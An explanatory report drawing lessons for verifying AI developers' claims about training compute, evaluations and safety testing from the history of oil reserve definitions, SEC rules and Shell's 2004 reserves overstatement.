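# Verifying what AI developers report about compute, capabilities and safety testing: lessons from petroleum reserve auditing

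## What oil companies and AI developers report, and why it is hard to check

Petroleum reserves are the oil and gas that a company or state expects to recover and sell from fields it has already found. Investors value oil companies partly on their reserves, and companies with shares on American markets must publish the portion they are most certain of. Nobody can inspect the oil itself, so engineers estimate the quantity from drilling records, rock samples and seismic surveys, most of which the company usually keeps private.

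Public statements by developers of artificial intelligence (AI) are also hard to check. A company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind trains a model by running a program that processes large amounts of text and other data and adjusts the model's internal numbers until it performs well. The company may then state how much computing the training took, what the model can do, and how staff tested it for dangerous behaviour. Governments have begun to attach legal duties to some of these statements, but regulators can check little of their content.

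The oil industry began international efforts to standardise its definitions in the 1930s, according to the Society of Petroleum Engineers' *Petroleum Resources Management System* (2018), the most widely accepted rulebook for classifying oil and gas. Professional societies, outside auditors and stock-market regulators have since come to share the work of defining, checking and correcting reserve figures. No published work seems to compare oil reserve reporting with AI developers' reporting at length, so this report infers the parallels from separate literatures.

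### A reserve figure is an estimate

Under the rulebook, oil counts as reserves only if it has been discovered, a defined project can recover it, the project makes commercial sense, and the oil is still in the ground on the date of the estimate. Reserves therefore depend on more than geology. If a company takes its share of output under a production-sharing contract with a government, its reserves typically fall when the oil price rises, even though the amount of oil underground is the same, because fewer barrels now repay its costs.

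Early in a field's life, before there is much production to learn from, engineers mostly use the volumetric method. Harrell and Cronquist, in *Estimation of Primary Reserves of Crude Oil, Natural Gas, and Condensate*, a handbook chapter, break it into three steps: work out the volume of rock that holds oil, work out how much oil each unit of that rock contains, and estimate the fraction that wells will bring up. As a formula:

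Reserves = area × thickness × porosity × oil saturation × recovery factor ÷ shrinkage

Porosity is the share of the rock made up of tiny open spaces. Oil saturation is the share of those spaces that oil fills, and water usually fills the rest. Shrinkage accounts for the gas that bubbles out of the oil on its way to the surface, leaving less liquid to sell. An invented field, for example, might cover 10 square kilometres and have oil-bearing rock 20 metres thick.

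| Quantity | Assumed value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Area × thickness | 10 km² × 20 m | 200 million m³ of rock |
| Porosity | 20% | 40 million m³ of open space |
| Oil saturation | 75% | 30 million m³ of oil underground |
| Shrinkage | divide by 1.2 | 25 million m³ at the surface, about 157 million barrels |
| Recovery factor, cautious | 20% | 5 million m³, about 31 million barrels |
| Recovery factor, hopeful | 35% | 8.75 million m³, about 55 million barrels |

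When the engineer raises the recovery factor from 20% to 35%, the reserves rise by three quarters, though no fact about the rock has changed. Both values are realistic. *Recovery rates, enhanced oil recovery and technological limits* (Muggeridge, Cockin and colleagues, 2014) puts the average for mature oilfields worldwide between 20% and 40%. It explains the low figure by treating recovery as the product of four fractions. Operators usually inject water to push oil towards the wells, and the first fraction is the share of oil that the water dislodges from the pores it reaches. The second is the share of the connected reservoir that the water sweeps through, the third is the share of the reservoir that connects to the wells, and the fourth is the share that the operator can extract before physical or commercial limits end the field's life. If each fraction is 80%, the field yields only 41%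 of its oil.

Because the four fractions are multiplied together, small differences in each make a large difference to the recovery factor. Four fractions of about 67% give a recovery factor of 20%, and four of about 77% give 35%. An engineer who is ten percentage points more optimistic on each judgement therefore reaches a much higher estimate, though it would be hard to call any one of those judgements dishonest. The data cannot easily show which estimate is right because, as Muggeridge and colleagues note, engineers have almost no information on how easily fluid flows through the rock at small scales between wells.

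Estimates of the rock's thickness are also uncertain. Only the part that can usefully produce oil should count, and Harrell and Cronquist call this "net pay" one of the most important inputs and one of the most subjective. The count also depends on the analyst's purpose. An analyst deciding whether to complete a new well may count conservatively, to avoid paying for a poor one, while an analyst who wants the total oil in place will count more of the same rock. Suppose one analyst reads the invented field's well records and counts 16 metres, while another counts 24. Combined with the two recovery factors, these figures give reserves estimates from about 25 million to about 66 million barrels. Harrell and Cronquist advise that reserve calculations are good to two significant figures at most. The Society of Petroleum Engineers treats the proper result as a range, and the industry has names for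 how certain each part of that range is.

Once wells have produced for a while, engineers can estimate reserves from falling pressure and output instead of from maps, which usually narrows the range of estimates. A company that booked 55 million barrels in a field that yields 31 million will eventually have to admit it, but that may take decades. Until then, outsiders see a published total and perhaps some explanation of changes since the previous year, while the company holds the well records behind the total.

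### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and it places extra duties on the developers of such models.

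Compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, but it is attractive to regulators for practical reasons. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three: large training runs need buildings and electricity that others can detect, governments can restrict access to advanced chips, and operations can be counted. Data and algorithms are much easier to copy and hide.

A compute figure is more like past production, which oil companies measure, than reserves, which they forecast. The operations have already happened, so there is a true total. In principle, this makes compute the easiest of the AI claims to check, but even an honest total depends on which operations are counted. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of chips that repeat some operations during training to save memory. An operator might declare a run of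 10^25 FLOP when the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. With the same proportion of repeated work, a run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP without the repeats comes to 1.2 × 10^25 with them. The two counts fall on opposite sides of the European threshold of 10^25, so a rule has to specify whether repeated operations count.

A developer can report a false compute total more easily than its physical footprint suggests, because it holds the records of which chips ran, for how long and on what. If it rents the chips, the cloud company also has billing records, but if it owns the data centre, no one else may have records to compare. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a developer that declares 80% of its data centre to be busy with inference, the work of answering users' requests, and 20% with training, when the whole site is training one model. The declaration would understate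 the training by a factor of five, and a count of the chips from outside would not reveal this. A developer could also present one large run as several small unrelated ones.

AI developers often do not publish even a figure that outsiders could check. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third in an annual series that scores developers on what they disclose, found that training compute and training data were among the subjects that companies disclosed least about. Outsiders therefore rely on estimates. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates the computing power that five leading developers use and gives each estimate a range that it considers 90% likely to contain the true value. It warned in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that these estimates were more tentative than its usual data. The estimates also cover each company's total computing power,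 so anyone who wants the compute behind one model must still guess how much of the total went to that model.

### Capability evaluations

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. It is often a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that is scored. It can also test for a dangerous skill, such as finding ways to break into computer systems.

Test scores are easier for outsiders to check than compute figures. Once a developer releases a model, anyone with an account can question it and, if the test is public, try to reproduce the score. An oil analyst would have to drill a well to make a similar check. But the developer still controls most of what determines a score's meaning: the exact version of the model, the instructions and tools it had, the number of attempts, and the training data. If the training data included test questions, which researchers call train-test overlap,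 the model may be recalling answers instead of working them out. Only someone with access to the training data can search for this overlap directly.

Developers publish evaluations, but *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* criticizes companies for giving limited detail on methods, involving few third parties, making results hard to reproduce and reporting little about train-test overlap. A reader who sees only a score is in much the same position as an investor who is given a figure of 55 million barrels without the recovery factor.

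AI developers may be tempted to overstate some results and understate others. A company selling a model wants a high score in mathematics or programming, but it would benefit from a low score on a test of dangerous skills, where a high one might delay the release or bring new obligations. Oil companies, by contrast, are mostly tempted to overstate their reserves.

### Safety testing and risk reports

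Safety testing covers the dangerous-skill trials just described, attempts to make the model misbehave, and checks on whether its safeguards work. In a risk report, a developer uses such results as evidence to argue that the risk from its models is acceptable.

The company holds almost all the evidence, including internal versions of the model that the public never uses, test transcripts, records of how staff monitor the model at work, and unannounced incidents. Outsiders reading the document the company chose to publish can judge whether its argument is coherent, but they cannot tell which results the company left out.

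Access alone would not let outsiders verify everything. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI* says that outsiders could verify, now or soon, the amount and location of computing power and whether developers follow protocols for safety evaluation. It also warns that many properties of advanced models are hard to verify even for the people who built them, because techniques for reading a model's inner workings are not yet reliable enough. An inspector might well confirm that a developer ran the tests it described, but would find it harder to judge whether those tests justify concluding that the model is safe, and the developer may not know either.

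AI risk reports and oil reserve estimates are both forecasts based on partial evidence and expert judgement, but oil production later tests the reserve estimate. If a field produces half the expected barrels, the estimate was too high. A year without a disaster provides little evidence about a small risk of a very large one. A model with a 5% chance per year of causing a serious accident has a 95% chance of getting through its first year without one, so its developer's report will usually look sound after a year even if it understated the risk.

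### From definition to correction

In both fields, a reported figure passes through five steps before anyone should rely on it. Distinguishing these steps is useful because faults in different steps need different remedies.

1. **Define the quantity.** Somebody must decide whether oil that is too expensive to extract counts as reserves, or whether repeated operations count as training compute. Until they do, two honest companies can report different numbers for the same thing.
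2. **Estimate it.** Engineers choose a recovery factor; developers tally operations, run a test or weigh a risk. Judgement enters here, and so does wishful thinking.
3. **Report it.** The company decides, within whatever rules exist, how much of its method and uncertainty to publish with the result.
4. **Have it checked.** Someone who does not depend on the answer examines the evidence. How much this is worth turns on what they may see and who pays them.
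5. **Correct it.** New data or a critical reviewer shows the figure to be wrong, and the company or a regulator changes it in public, with consequences if the error was careless or deliberate.

Regulation of training compute has largely stopped at the third step. Ansari reviewed the approaches of the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom and concluded that all three rely on figures that developers report about themselves. None had an independent technical way to confirm that a figure was accurate or that a developer had disclosed every relevant run. The European threshold is law, but developers calculate for themselves whether they reach it. The American reporting requirement came from an executive order that a later order revoked in January 2025, and the British government tests models by agreement with developers, without a legal mandate.

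When legal duties start at a compute threshold, developers that count their own compute have an incentive to report less, because a higher count could subject them to those duties. A regulator that cannot check the count may miss a model entirely, because it relies on the threshold to learn which models to examine. The UN Scientific Advisory Board states that self-reporting does not remove the need for external verification. It adds that governments that can confirm claims about each other's AI have less reason to assume the worst and race.

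Secrecy is the main obstacle. Even the location and size of a data centre can reveal strategically sensitive information, so the Board wants methods that confirm a claim without exposing the model or the company's proprietary information. Some of these methods would build the check into the chips. The Board expects sophisticated versions to take a few years to reach enough of the world's hardware, and it suggests starting with what is available sooner, including tamper-resistant digital records and, for now, more self-reporting.

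## How oil reserves came to be classified by certainty

Oil companies, engineers and regulators worked for about seventy years on the first of those five steps, defining the quantity, before they had a system that much of the world would use. Most changes came when someone wanted reserve figures for a new purpose and the existing definition did not suit it.

### From one category to three

The American Petroleum Institute, a trade body, defined proved oil reserves in 1936 and 1937 so that its annual estimates of US reserves would count the same thing each time, according to Harrell's lecture *Petroleum Reserves Estimates and Definitions* (2013). It continued the estimates until 1979.

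To decide how much to lend against one field, a bank needs an estimate of that field's reserves, not a national total. In 1962 the Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE) appointed twelve people, four of them from banks or insurance companies, to define proved reserves for valuing individual properties. They took almost three years, and SPE's board approved their definition in 1965 by seven votes to three, with two abstentions. The American Gas Association dissented. Under the definition, proved reserves were the quantities that data "demonstrate with reasonable certainty" to be recoverable from known reservoirs under existing economic and operating conditions. Estimates were to be technical judgements "not knowingly influenced by attitudes of conservatism or optimism". The definition did not specify a probability for reasonable certainty, so one engineer might take it to mean an 80% chance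 and another 95%.

Proved reserves became a legal matter after the Arab oil embargo of 1973–74. *Modernization of Oil and Gas Reporting*, a 2008 rule from the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traces the change to a 1975 act of Congress. The act told the SEC to make sure that oil and gas producers followed proper accounting practices, and the SEC adopted its own definition of proved reserves in 1978. Under its rules, companies had to publish their proved reserves and could not include less certain quantities in their SEC filings. They generally needed production or a flow test, a trial run of a well, to show that a reservoir would produce. They used the price on the last day of their financial year to decide which oil was worth extracting.

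Using a single day's price was less arbitrary in 1978 than it sounds now. *Significant Differences in Proved Reserves Estimates Using SPE/WPC Definitions*, an engineering paper, notes that oil and gas prices were fairly stable then, that producers sold almost all their gas on long-term contracts, and that most publicly owned companies had their reserves in the United States. The definition suited later conditions less well, and in 1999 the SEC began to check compliance more closely. Shell cut its proved reserves in 2004 because it had counted oil that did not meet the SEC's definition.

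Proved reserves also leave out oil that a company will probably produce, which makes them a poor basis for planning. In 1987 SPE and the World Petroleum Congress, an international industry body, each published definitions that added probable and possible reserves. The two organisations had worked separately but produced "strikingly similar" definitions, according to SPE's *Petroleum Reserves and Resources Definitions*. They agreed on joint principles in 1996 and merged the definitions in 1997.

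The merger also settled an argument about method. In 1987 SPE had accepted only deterministic estimates, in which an engineer chooses one value for each input, such as porosity or the recovery factor, and calculates one answer. In a probabilistic estimate the engineer gives each input a range, and a computer draws many random combinations to show how likely each total is. The 1997 definitions allowed both methods. For probabilistic estimates, SPE's *Petroleum Reserves Definitions* (1997) at last gave numbers:

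- **Proved (1P):** at least a 90% chance that the field yields this much or more.
- **Proved plus probable (2P):** at least a 50% chance.
- **Proved plus probable plus possible (3P):** at least a 10% chance.

The percentages apply to running totals. If a field's three totals are 60, 100 and 140 million barrels, its probable reserves are the 40 million between the first two, and the company has about a 10% chance of recovering the whole 140 million.

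### Separating doubts about the rock from doubts about the project

Under the 1997 definitions, a barrel could count as possible either because engineers were unsure that the oil was there or because the company might need a higher oil price to extract it profitably. A reader who saw only the total could not tell which reason applied.

In 2000 SPE, the Congress and the American Association of Petroleum Geologists extended the classification to oil that was not yet commercial or not yet discovered. In 2007 they and a society of reserves evaluators issued the Petroleum Resources Management System (PRMS), which sorts every estimate along two axes. The horizontal axis shows how uncertain the quantity is, and the vertical axis shows the chance of commerciality, meaning the chance that a company will commit to a project and bring it into commercial production.

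| Class | State of the project | Low estimate | Best estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserves | Discovered and commercial | 1P | 2P | 3P |
| Contingent resources | Discovered, not yet commercial | 1C | 2C | 3C |
| Prospective resources | Not yet discovered | 1U | 2U | 3U |

"Resources" is a wider term than "reserves" and covers all the petroleum in the earth's crust, including what nobody will ever extract. A large resource figure may therefore be worth little. If a company gives an undrilled prospect a 30% chance of holding a significant amount of oil, and a 50% chance of being developed after a discovery, the prospect has only a 15% chance of being developed commercially. The Society of Petroleum Engineers warns against adding the three classes together without allowing for these risks.

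To move a project from contingent resources to reserves, a company must show that it firmly intends to go ahead. It needs a workable development plan, a reasonable start date (normally within five years), and finance that it has or is very likely to get. It must expect the project to make money and meet its own investment criteria. It also needs a market for the oil, access to production and transport facilities, and legal and government approvals that are in place or expected. The company applies the commercial test to its best estimate. If the project would lose money under the low estimate, the company may report 2P and 3P reserves but no proved reserves.

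Oil can be reclassified as reserves without any new knowledge of the rock. Suppose a company has discovered a field with low, best and high estimates of 60, 100 and 140 million barrels, but has no pipeline to carry the oil away. The three figures are contingent resources. If a government approves a pipeline and the company commits to the project, the same figures become reserves. Under PRMS, the company may not change its technical estimates without new technical information. If the low case is profitable, the company can add 60 million barrels to its proved reserves without drilling another well. If the company later looks likely to abandon the project, it must move all three figures back to contingent resources.

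SPE and its partners revised PRMS in 2018, after a four-year review, mainly to clarify points that users had found ambiguous. *An Update of the Global Standard in Reserves/Resources Classification and Definitions* (JPT, 2018) lists the changes. A company may not assume one oil price for its proved reserves and a higher one for its possible reserves, so the categories can no longer mix different kinds of uncertainty as the 1997 definitions allowed. It also may not put a project's low estimate in one class and its high estimate in another. The five-year benchmark for starting development applies to all reserves, not only proved ones, and a project cannot have possible reserves alone unless a neighbouring project has 2P reserves.

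The definitions and guidelines have grown longer with each attempt to make them clearer. Vanorsdale (2022), in *Guidelines for Application of the Petroleum Resources Management System*, counts 4 pages of definitions in 2000 and 49 in the first PRMS. The guidelines for applying them grew from 139 pages in 2001 to 221 in 2011, and the 2022 edition was expected to be about twice that length. SPE now keeps a public list of errors and proposed edits to the guidelines, and its *Change Log* (2024) says that it publishes a new edition about every five years. Engineers still have to decide what counts as a reasonable start date or a likely approval.

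### Why 90% estimates cannot simply be added

An oil company usually has many fields and reports their total reserves. If it adds up the proved reserves of each field, the sum no longer has a 90% chance of being met.

Suppose a company has ten fields like the one above. Recovery from each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 100 million barrels. Each field has a 90% chance of yielding at least 60 million barrels (its P90) and a 10% chance of yielding at least 140 million (its P10). Suppose also that the fields are independent, so a low recovery from one doesn't change the odds for the others.

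On a bell curve, the P90 lies 1.28 standard deviations below the mean. Each field's standard deviation is therefore 40 ÷ 1.28, or about 31 million barrels. When independent quantities are added, their means add up, but their standard deviations grow only with the square root of the number of fields, because good and bad surprises partly cancel. The total has a mean of 1,000 million barrels and a standard deviation of about 31.2 × √10, or 98.7 million. Its P90 is:

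1,000 − (1.28 × 98.7) ≈ 874 million barrels

| Estimate for ten fields (million barrels) | Adding the field figures | Calculating from the combined distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Proved (P90) | 600 | 874 |
| Proved plus probable (P50) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Proved plus probable plus possible (P10) | 1,400 | 1,126 |

The company would have only about one chance in 40,000 of recovering less than the simple 1P sum of 600 million barrels, and the same chance of recovering at least the 3P sum of 1,400 million. The labels imply a 10% chance of each, so the 1P sum is far too low and the 3P sum far too high.

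The 874 million figure assumes that the fields are independent. Ten fields may share a geological model, and if the model is wrong, all ten may hold less oil than expected. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of fields, the P90 of the total falls to about 703 million. If the fields always rise and fall together, it is 600 million. Outsiders would find it very hard to check the correlation, so a company allowed to report such a total could raise it by assuming a lower correlation.

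PRMS therefore recommends that companies combine estimates statistically only up to the level of a field, property or project, use simple addition above that, and warn readers that total proved reserves may be very conservative. The SEC also requires simple addition. Both rules make totals somewhat less accurate but prevent companies from inflating them by claiming that their estimates are independent. A company can still affect its total somewhat by deciding what counts as one project, since it may combine reservoirs statistically within a project but not across several.

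Adding up Epoch AI's estimates of five AI developers' computing power would raise the same difficulty. The sum of the five lower limits would understate the lower limit for the total if the errors were independent, but not if Epoch AI had made the same mistake about all five.

### What the SEC changed in 2008

By the 2000s SPE was pressing for change, pointing out in *Why a Universal Language for Evaluating Reserves Is Needed* that it had revised its definition of proved reserves several times since 1978 while the SEC had kept its own. SPE was promoting its own standard, but almost everyone who commented on the SEC's proposals also wanted some revision. In 2008 the SEC adopted new rules for annual reports for financial years ending on or after 31 December 2009. It took many definitions from PRMS, including the 90%, 50% and 10% tests, and included oil sands and shale in oil and gas reserves.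 It declined to require companies to hire outside auditors.

Companies now estimate proved reserves using the average of the prices on the first day of each of the previous twelve months. Suppose a field needs $60 a barrel to break even, and this average is $70, but the price falls to $45 on the last day of the year. The company would have had to remove the field from its proved reserves under the 1978 rule, but can keep it under the new one. Some commenters wanted companies to use futures prices or their own forecasts, which managers use to make decisions. The SEC refused because each company would then make different assumptions. It wanted investors to be able to compare quantities of oil, and did not intend reserves to measure market value.

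Companies no longer need a flow test or actual production to establish reserves if they can use "reliable technology" instead. The SEC defines this as field-tested technology that gives consistent, repeatable results in the same rock formation or a similar one. It had proposed that a method should lead to correct conclusions at least 90% of the time, but dropped the number after commenters said companies would struggle to verify it. It also dropped a requirement that the technology be widely accepted, because that would have excluded methods companies had developed privately. Investors receive only a short summary of the technologies used to establish new reserves, though SEC staff may ask for the supporting data.

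To explain "reasonable certainty", the SEC adopted SPE's phrase "high degree of confidence" and added a test that outsiders can partly apply. As new data arrive, the estimate of a field's total recovery should be much more likely to rise or stay the same than to fall. One downward revision proves little, but a company that repeatedly cuts its proved reserves for technical reasons has probably not been applying the standard.

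Companies may normally keep undeveloped oil in their reserves for only five years. Without such a limit, a company could keep reporting oil from a project it had quietly abandoned. The SEC first proposed allowing exceptions only in "unusual" circumstances, but changed the word to "specific" after companies objected that oil sands and remote projects routinely take longer. The SEC's *Oil and Gas Reporting Modernization* (2024), a guide for smaller companies, says that companies must explain why large undeveloped quantities in a field or country have stayed on the books for five years or more.

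### The case for and against less certain figures

The SEC also allowed, but did not require, companies to publish probable and possible reserves. Supporters argued that this would give investors a fuller picture of a company's prospects and show them more of what managers see when deciding where to invest.

If only proved reserves count, companies also have a reason to report less certain barrels as proved. One industry contact told a columnist for Hart Energy, a trade publisher, that many operators took their best estimate, discounted it a little and reported the result as proved: "folks try to jam it all into proved". This is one unnamed person's account, but the incentive is clear. Suppose a company has proved reserves of 60 million barrels and a best estimate of 100 million. If it reports 90 million as proved, it looks 50% larger than an identical company that reports 60 million. If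 it can publish the 100 million as a 2P figure, it has less to gain from inflating the proved figure.

Opponents worried that investors would misunderstand estimates of probable and possible reserves and sue when the oil did not appear. Companies also use such different methods for these estimates that the results might not be comparable. Some feared that once a few companies published them, investors would press the rest to follow. The SEC replied that many companies already published these estimates on their websites and in press releases, apparently without confusing the market. It made disclosure voluntary, which left each company to weigh the risk of lawsuits. The drawback is that investors cannot compare a company that publishes 2P (proved plus probable) reserves with one that does not.

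Contingent and prospective resources stayed banned from SEC filings, with narrow exceptions. Five commenters had asked the SEC to allow them, and the law firm Davis Polk noted that companies already published these figures on their websites. The SEC had accepted that argument for probable reserves, but it judged resources too speculative. The distinction has some logic, because the SEC's definition of reserves requires a reasonable expectation of permits and finance, while contingent resources may belong to a project that nobody has decided to build. One exception lets a company in a takeover publish resource estimates it has already given to the bidder, so that its shareholders know as much as the buyer.

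### One field under two sets of rules

SEC and PRMS figures can still differ widely, mostly because they use different prices. The 1997 definitions based proved reserves on current economic conditions, as the SEC did, but PRMS normally uses the company's own forecast. Suppose the earlier field, with estimates of 60, 100 and 140 million barrels, costs $3 billion to develop and $15 a barrel to operate, ignoring taxes and interest. The oil price averaged $50 a barrel over the past year, but the company expects $75.

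Under PRMS, the low case yields 60 million × ($75 − $15), or $3.6 billion, which covers the $3 billion development cost. If the project meets the other tests, the company has 60 million barrels of proved reserves. Under the SEC's rules, the low case yields 60 million × ($50 − $15), or $2.1 billion, which does not cover the cost, so the company has no proved reserves. Once the company has built the field, it needs to cover only its operating costs, and its proved reserves under the SEC's rules rise from zero to 60 million barrels. PRMS also lets companies use average past prices, in which case the company would have no proved reserves before development either.

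Under a production-sharing contract, the SEC's lower price would give the company more reserves, because it is repaid for its costs in oil. If it is owed $3 billion, it receives 40 million barrels at $75 a barrel, but 60 million at $50.

The two systems also differ on how profitable a project must be. Under PRMS, a project must meet the company's own investment criteria, which usually include a minimum rate of return. If two companies own equal shares of a field expected to return 10% a year, a company that requires 8% may count its share as reserves, while one that requires 15% may not. The SEC left required returns out of its definition for this reason, and instead asks whether the oil will bring in more than it costs to produce. Stock exchanges in Britain, Australia, Hong Kong and South Africa recognise PRMS, as Harrell notes, so a company listed in both London and New York may honestly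 publish two different figures for the same field.

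## Shell's overstated reserves, 2004

On 9 January 2004 Shell announced that it would remove 3.9 billion barrels of oil equivalent (boe) from its proved reserves. This unit combines oil and gas by energy content. Three more announcements by 24 May brought the total to 4.47 billion boe, about 23% of the proved reserves Shell had reported for the end of 2002. The SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2004) attributes the overstatement to Shell's desire to appear to be replacing the oil it produced, internal guidelines that were looser than the regulator's definition of proved reserves, and weak internal checks.

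Shell settled without admitting or denying these findings, so the findings did not go to trial. But its boards accepted in full a report by the law firm Davis Polk, which had reached similar conclusions from internal documents and about 130 interviews. Shell published the report's summary in *The report to the Group Audit Committee and the reserves recategorisation review* (2004).

Most of the oil and gas probably existed, and Shell expected to return about 85% of it to proved reserves within ten years. Much of it belonged to projects that had no customer, no firm plan or no decision to build, and PRMS would now class such quantities as contingent resources. The correction reduced Shell's standard estimate of future cash flows by 9%, far less than the 23% cut in volume, and its annual earnings by less than 1%. Even so, shares in Shell Transport, one of the group's two parent companies, fell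 7.5% on 9 January and lost about £2.9 billion in value, according to the British financial regulator (FSA, *UK's Financial Services Authority Fines Shell £17,000,000 For Market Abuse*, 2004).

### The reserves replacement ratio

An oil company uses up its reserves as it produces. Its reserves replacement ratio is the net quantity it adds to proved reserves in a year, divided by that year's production. A ratio below 100% means its proved reserves are shrinking.

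By 1997 Shell had reported lower ratios than its competitors for several years. Walter van de Vijver, who ran its exploration and production division from 2001, called the ratio for 2003 "the most important share price 'influencer'" in an email that Davis Polk found. Shell also included reserves in the scorecards it used to set pay. Davis Polk thought the size of the effect on pay was irrelevant, because staff had come to see it as important.

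When Shell corrected its reserves, its ratio for 1998–2002 fell from 100% to about 80%. The SEC's yearly figures show when the overstatement helped:

| Year | Overstatement at year end (billion boe) | Ratio first reported | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 3.13 | – | – |
| 1998 | 3.78 | 182% | 134% |
| 1999 | 4.58 | 56% | −5% |
| 2000 | 4.84 | 69% | 50% |
| 2001 | 4.53 | 74% | 97% |
| 2002 | 4.47 | 117% | 121% |

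An overstatement raises the ratio only while it is growing. Shell's reserves at the end of 2003 equalled 10.2 years of production, according to The Irish Times' *Shell revises proved oil and gas reserves*, which implies output of about 1.4 billion boe a year. In 1999 the overstatement grew by 0.8 billion boe, equal to 57% of a year's output at that rate. This accounts for most of the gap between the 56% ratio Shell reported and the corrected figure of −5%. In 2001 the overstatement shrank, so Shell reported a lower ratio than the corrected one.

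The same arithmetic discouraged managers from correcting old mistakes. Removing 550 million boe in one year would lower that year's ratio by about 39 points, even if someone else had made the mistake years before.

### How the overstatement grew

In 1997 Shell's exploration and production division set up a team to find out whether the company counted its reserves more cautiously than its competitors. The team reported that Shell was more cautious about developed reserves, which existing wells can produce, but counted undeveloped ones, which need new wells or major spending, early. The team considered using deterministic estimates everywhere, as American competitors did. This would probably have raised the developed figure and lowered the undeveloped one, so the total might hardly have changed.

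Shell instead mixed the two methods. From 1998 it kept probabilistic estimates for "immature" fields but told its local operating units to raise proved reserves in "mature" fields to the best estimate. For a mature field with a proved figure of 60 million barrels and a best estimate of 100 million, proved reserves would rise by two thirds without any new oil being found. In effect, Shell got the increase in reported reserves that the American method offered and avoided most of the decrease.

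Using the best estimate instead of the cautious one is more defensible in old fields, because years of production narrow the gap between them. But Shell usually counted a field as mature once it had produced more than 30% of its expected reserves, so most of its oil could still be underground. Some units, particularly in Nigeria, also raised their figures without the detailed analysis needed to support them. The change in method accounted for nearly 40% of the proved reserves that Shell added in 1998, and for more than 1.2 billion boe by 2001. Shell told investors about it in one sentence of its annual report: "Estimation methods have been refined during 1998."

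The new method explains only part of the problem, because the overstatement had already reached 3.13 billion boe by the end of 1997. Until September 2003, Shell's guidelines also allowed staff to count oil and gas in undeveloped regions even when there was no market for it or no commitment to develop the field. The guidelines did not require staff to remove reserves that no longer qualified, and advised caution about removing them, to "minimize fluctuations".

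Gorgon is a gas field off north-western Australia. In 1997 Shell counted more than 550 million barrels of oil equivalent there as proved because a possible buyer had shown interest. Shell had no sales contract, no firm development plan and no final investment decision. The Asian economic crisis then delayed any sale, and Shell learned that none of its partners had counted any of the gas as proved. Davis Polk could find no written record of who had decided to count it, or why.

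In 1999 the field's operator found that Gorgon held more gas than expected. Shell did not add the extra gas to its proved reserves because it had no market, but kept the original 550 million boe, which also had no market. In 2000 regional managers suggested hiding the loss of Gorgon's reserves by removing them gradually as Shell added new ones from another field, Sunrise. The Sunrise reserves did not materialise. By September 2002 the official who coordinated Shell's reserves reporting wanted to keep Gorgon unless it became "absolutely clear" that development would not go ahead in a reasonable time. This reversed the SEC's test, under which a company must be reasonably certain that it *will* recover the gas. A later coordinator told Davis Polk that removing Gorgon had been "too big to swallow".

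Some critics blamed the rules instead. *Assessing the need for a better reserves reporting system* (Legault, 2004) cites the petroleum geologist Jean Laherrère's view that reporting no reserves for Gorgon would mislead shareholders, because the gas was there. That is a fair complaint about a system that allowed only proved reserves in SEC filings, but it does not justify reporting the gas as proved.

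In Nigeria, the problem was how much oil Shell could produce before its licences ended. A company can normally count only the oil it will produce before its licence ends, unless it can expect a renewal. If a licence has ten years left and the fields produce 100 million barrels a year, the company can recover 1 billion barrels at that rate. To report 1.5 billion, it must forecast average output of 150 million barrels a year.

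Shell's Nigerian forecasts assumed a more stable economy and higher production quotas from the Nigerian government and OPEC, the oil exporters' group, but output stayed well below the forecasts. In a January 2000 presentation, staff told the division's management that perhaps more than 600 million barrels of oil equivalent depended on forecasts that looked "reverse engineered" to support the reserves. Management stopped adding Nigerian reserves but removed none. Staff also put Shell's replacement ratio for 1999 at 37%, but management rejected that figure and reported 56%.

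Lawyers later advised Shell that its Nigerian business had the equivalent of a right to renew its licence. That answered one objection, but a 2003 review found about 750 million boe that no project in the business plans supported, and another 800 million from projects that were not mature enough even under Shell's own guidelines.

In Oman, Shell owned 34% of the national producer, Petroleum Development Oman. At the end of 2000 the two companies applied the 1998 method, which added 251 million barrels of oil equivalent to Shell's proved reserves. Within months output began to fall steeply, and the producer withdrew its long-term plan. It then adopted an "aspirational" production forecast, with Shell's encouragement, to support the reserves. By 2002 output was already falling, but the reserves figures could be met only if it stayed level until the licence expired in 2012.

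Shell had meanwhile agreed to pay the Omani government $30 million, the first instalment of an expected refund of fees it had received for booking the best-estimate reserves. It was therefore preparing to concede to the government that the reserves were too high while still reporting its share of them to investors as proved. It eventually removed 393 million barrels of oil equivalent (boe) from its proved reserves, of which 249 million were not tied to any identified project.

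### One part-time auditor

Shell let its operating units estimate their own reserves, so it relied on an internal auditor to catch mistakes. The auditor, a retired Shell engineer, worked part-time and without staff, and covered the company's operations worldwide. He visited each unit at most once every four years. He could not make a unit change its figures, and he reported to the managers of the division he audited. From January 1999 until September 2003 he gave no "unsatisfactory" ratings, as the SEC (2004) also alleged in a parallel court complaint.

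He warned three times in his annual reports that the Nigerian reserves depended on unlikely increases in output, and in January 2002 he wrote that Shell's practice for new fields was sometimes "too lenient". But he also helped keep doubtful reserves on the books. He sometimes overruled more pessimistic local managers, and sometimes advised them to submit development plans that they were unlikely to carry out. He later told investigators that being more forceful "would probably have cost me my job".

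More staff would not have solved the whole problem, because Shell's reserves auditor gave the company's guidelines as much weight as the SEC's rules. Even a perfect check against the guidelines could have approved reserves that the SEC's rules did not allow. An AI developer could have the same weakness if it wrote its own safety standard and asked an employee to confirm only that colleagues had followed it.

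Sir Philip Watts, who had run exploration and production before becoming Shell's chairman in 2001, disputed the criticism of Shell's reserves auditor. In *Letter from Sir Philip Watts to the FSA* (2004), his lawyers wrote that KPMG, one of Shell's outside accounting firms, had confirmed the auditor's competence and independence in December 2002. If it did, KPMG's assurance meant little, because the auditor still reported to the people whose figures he checked.

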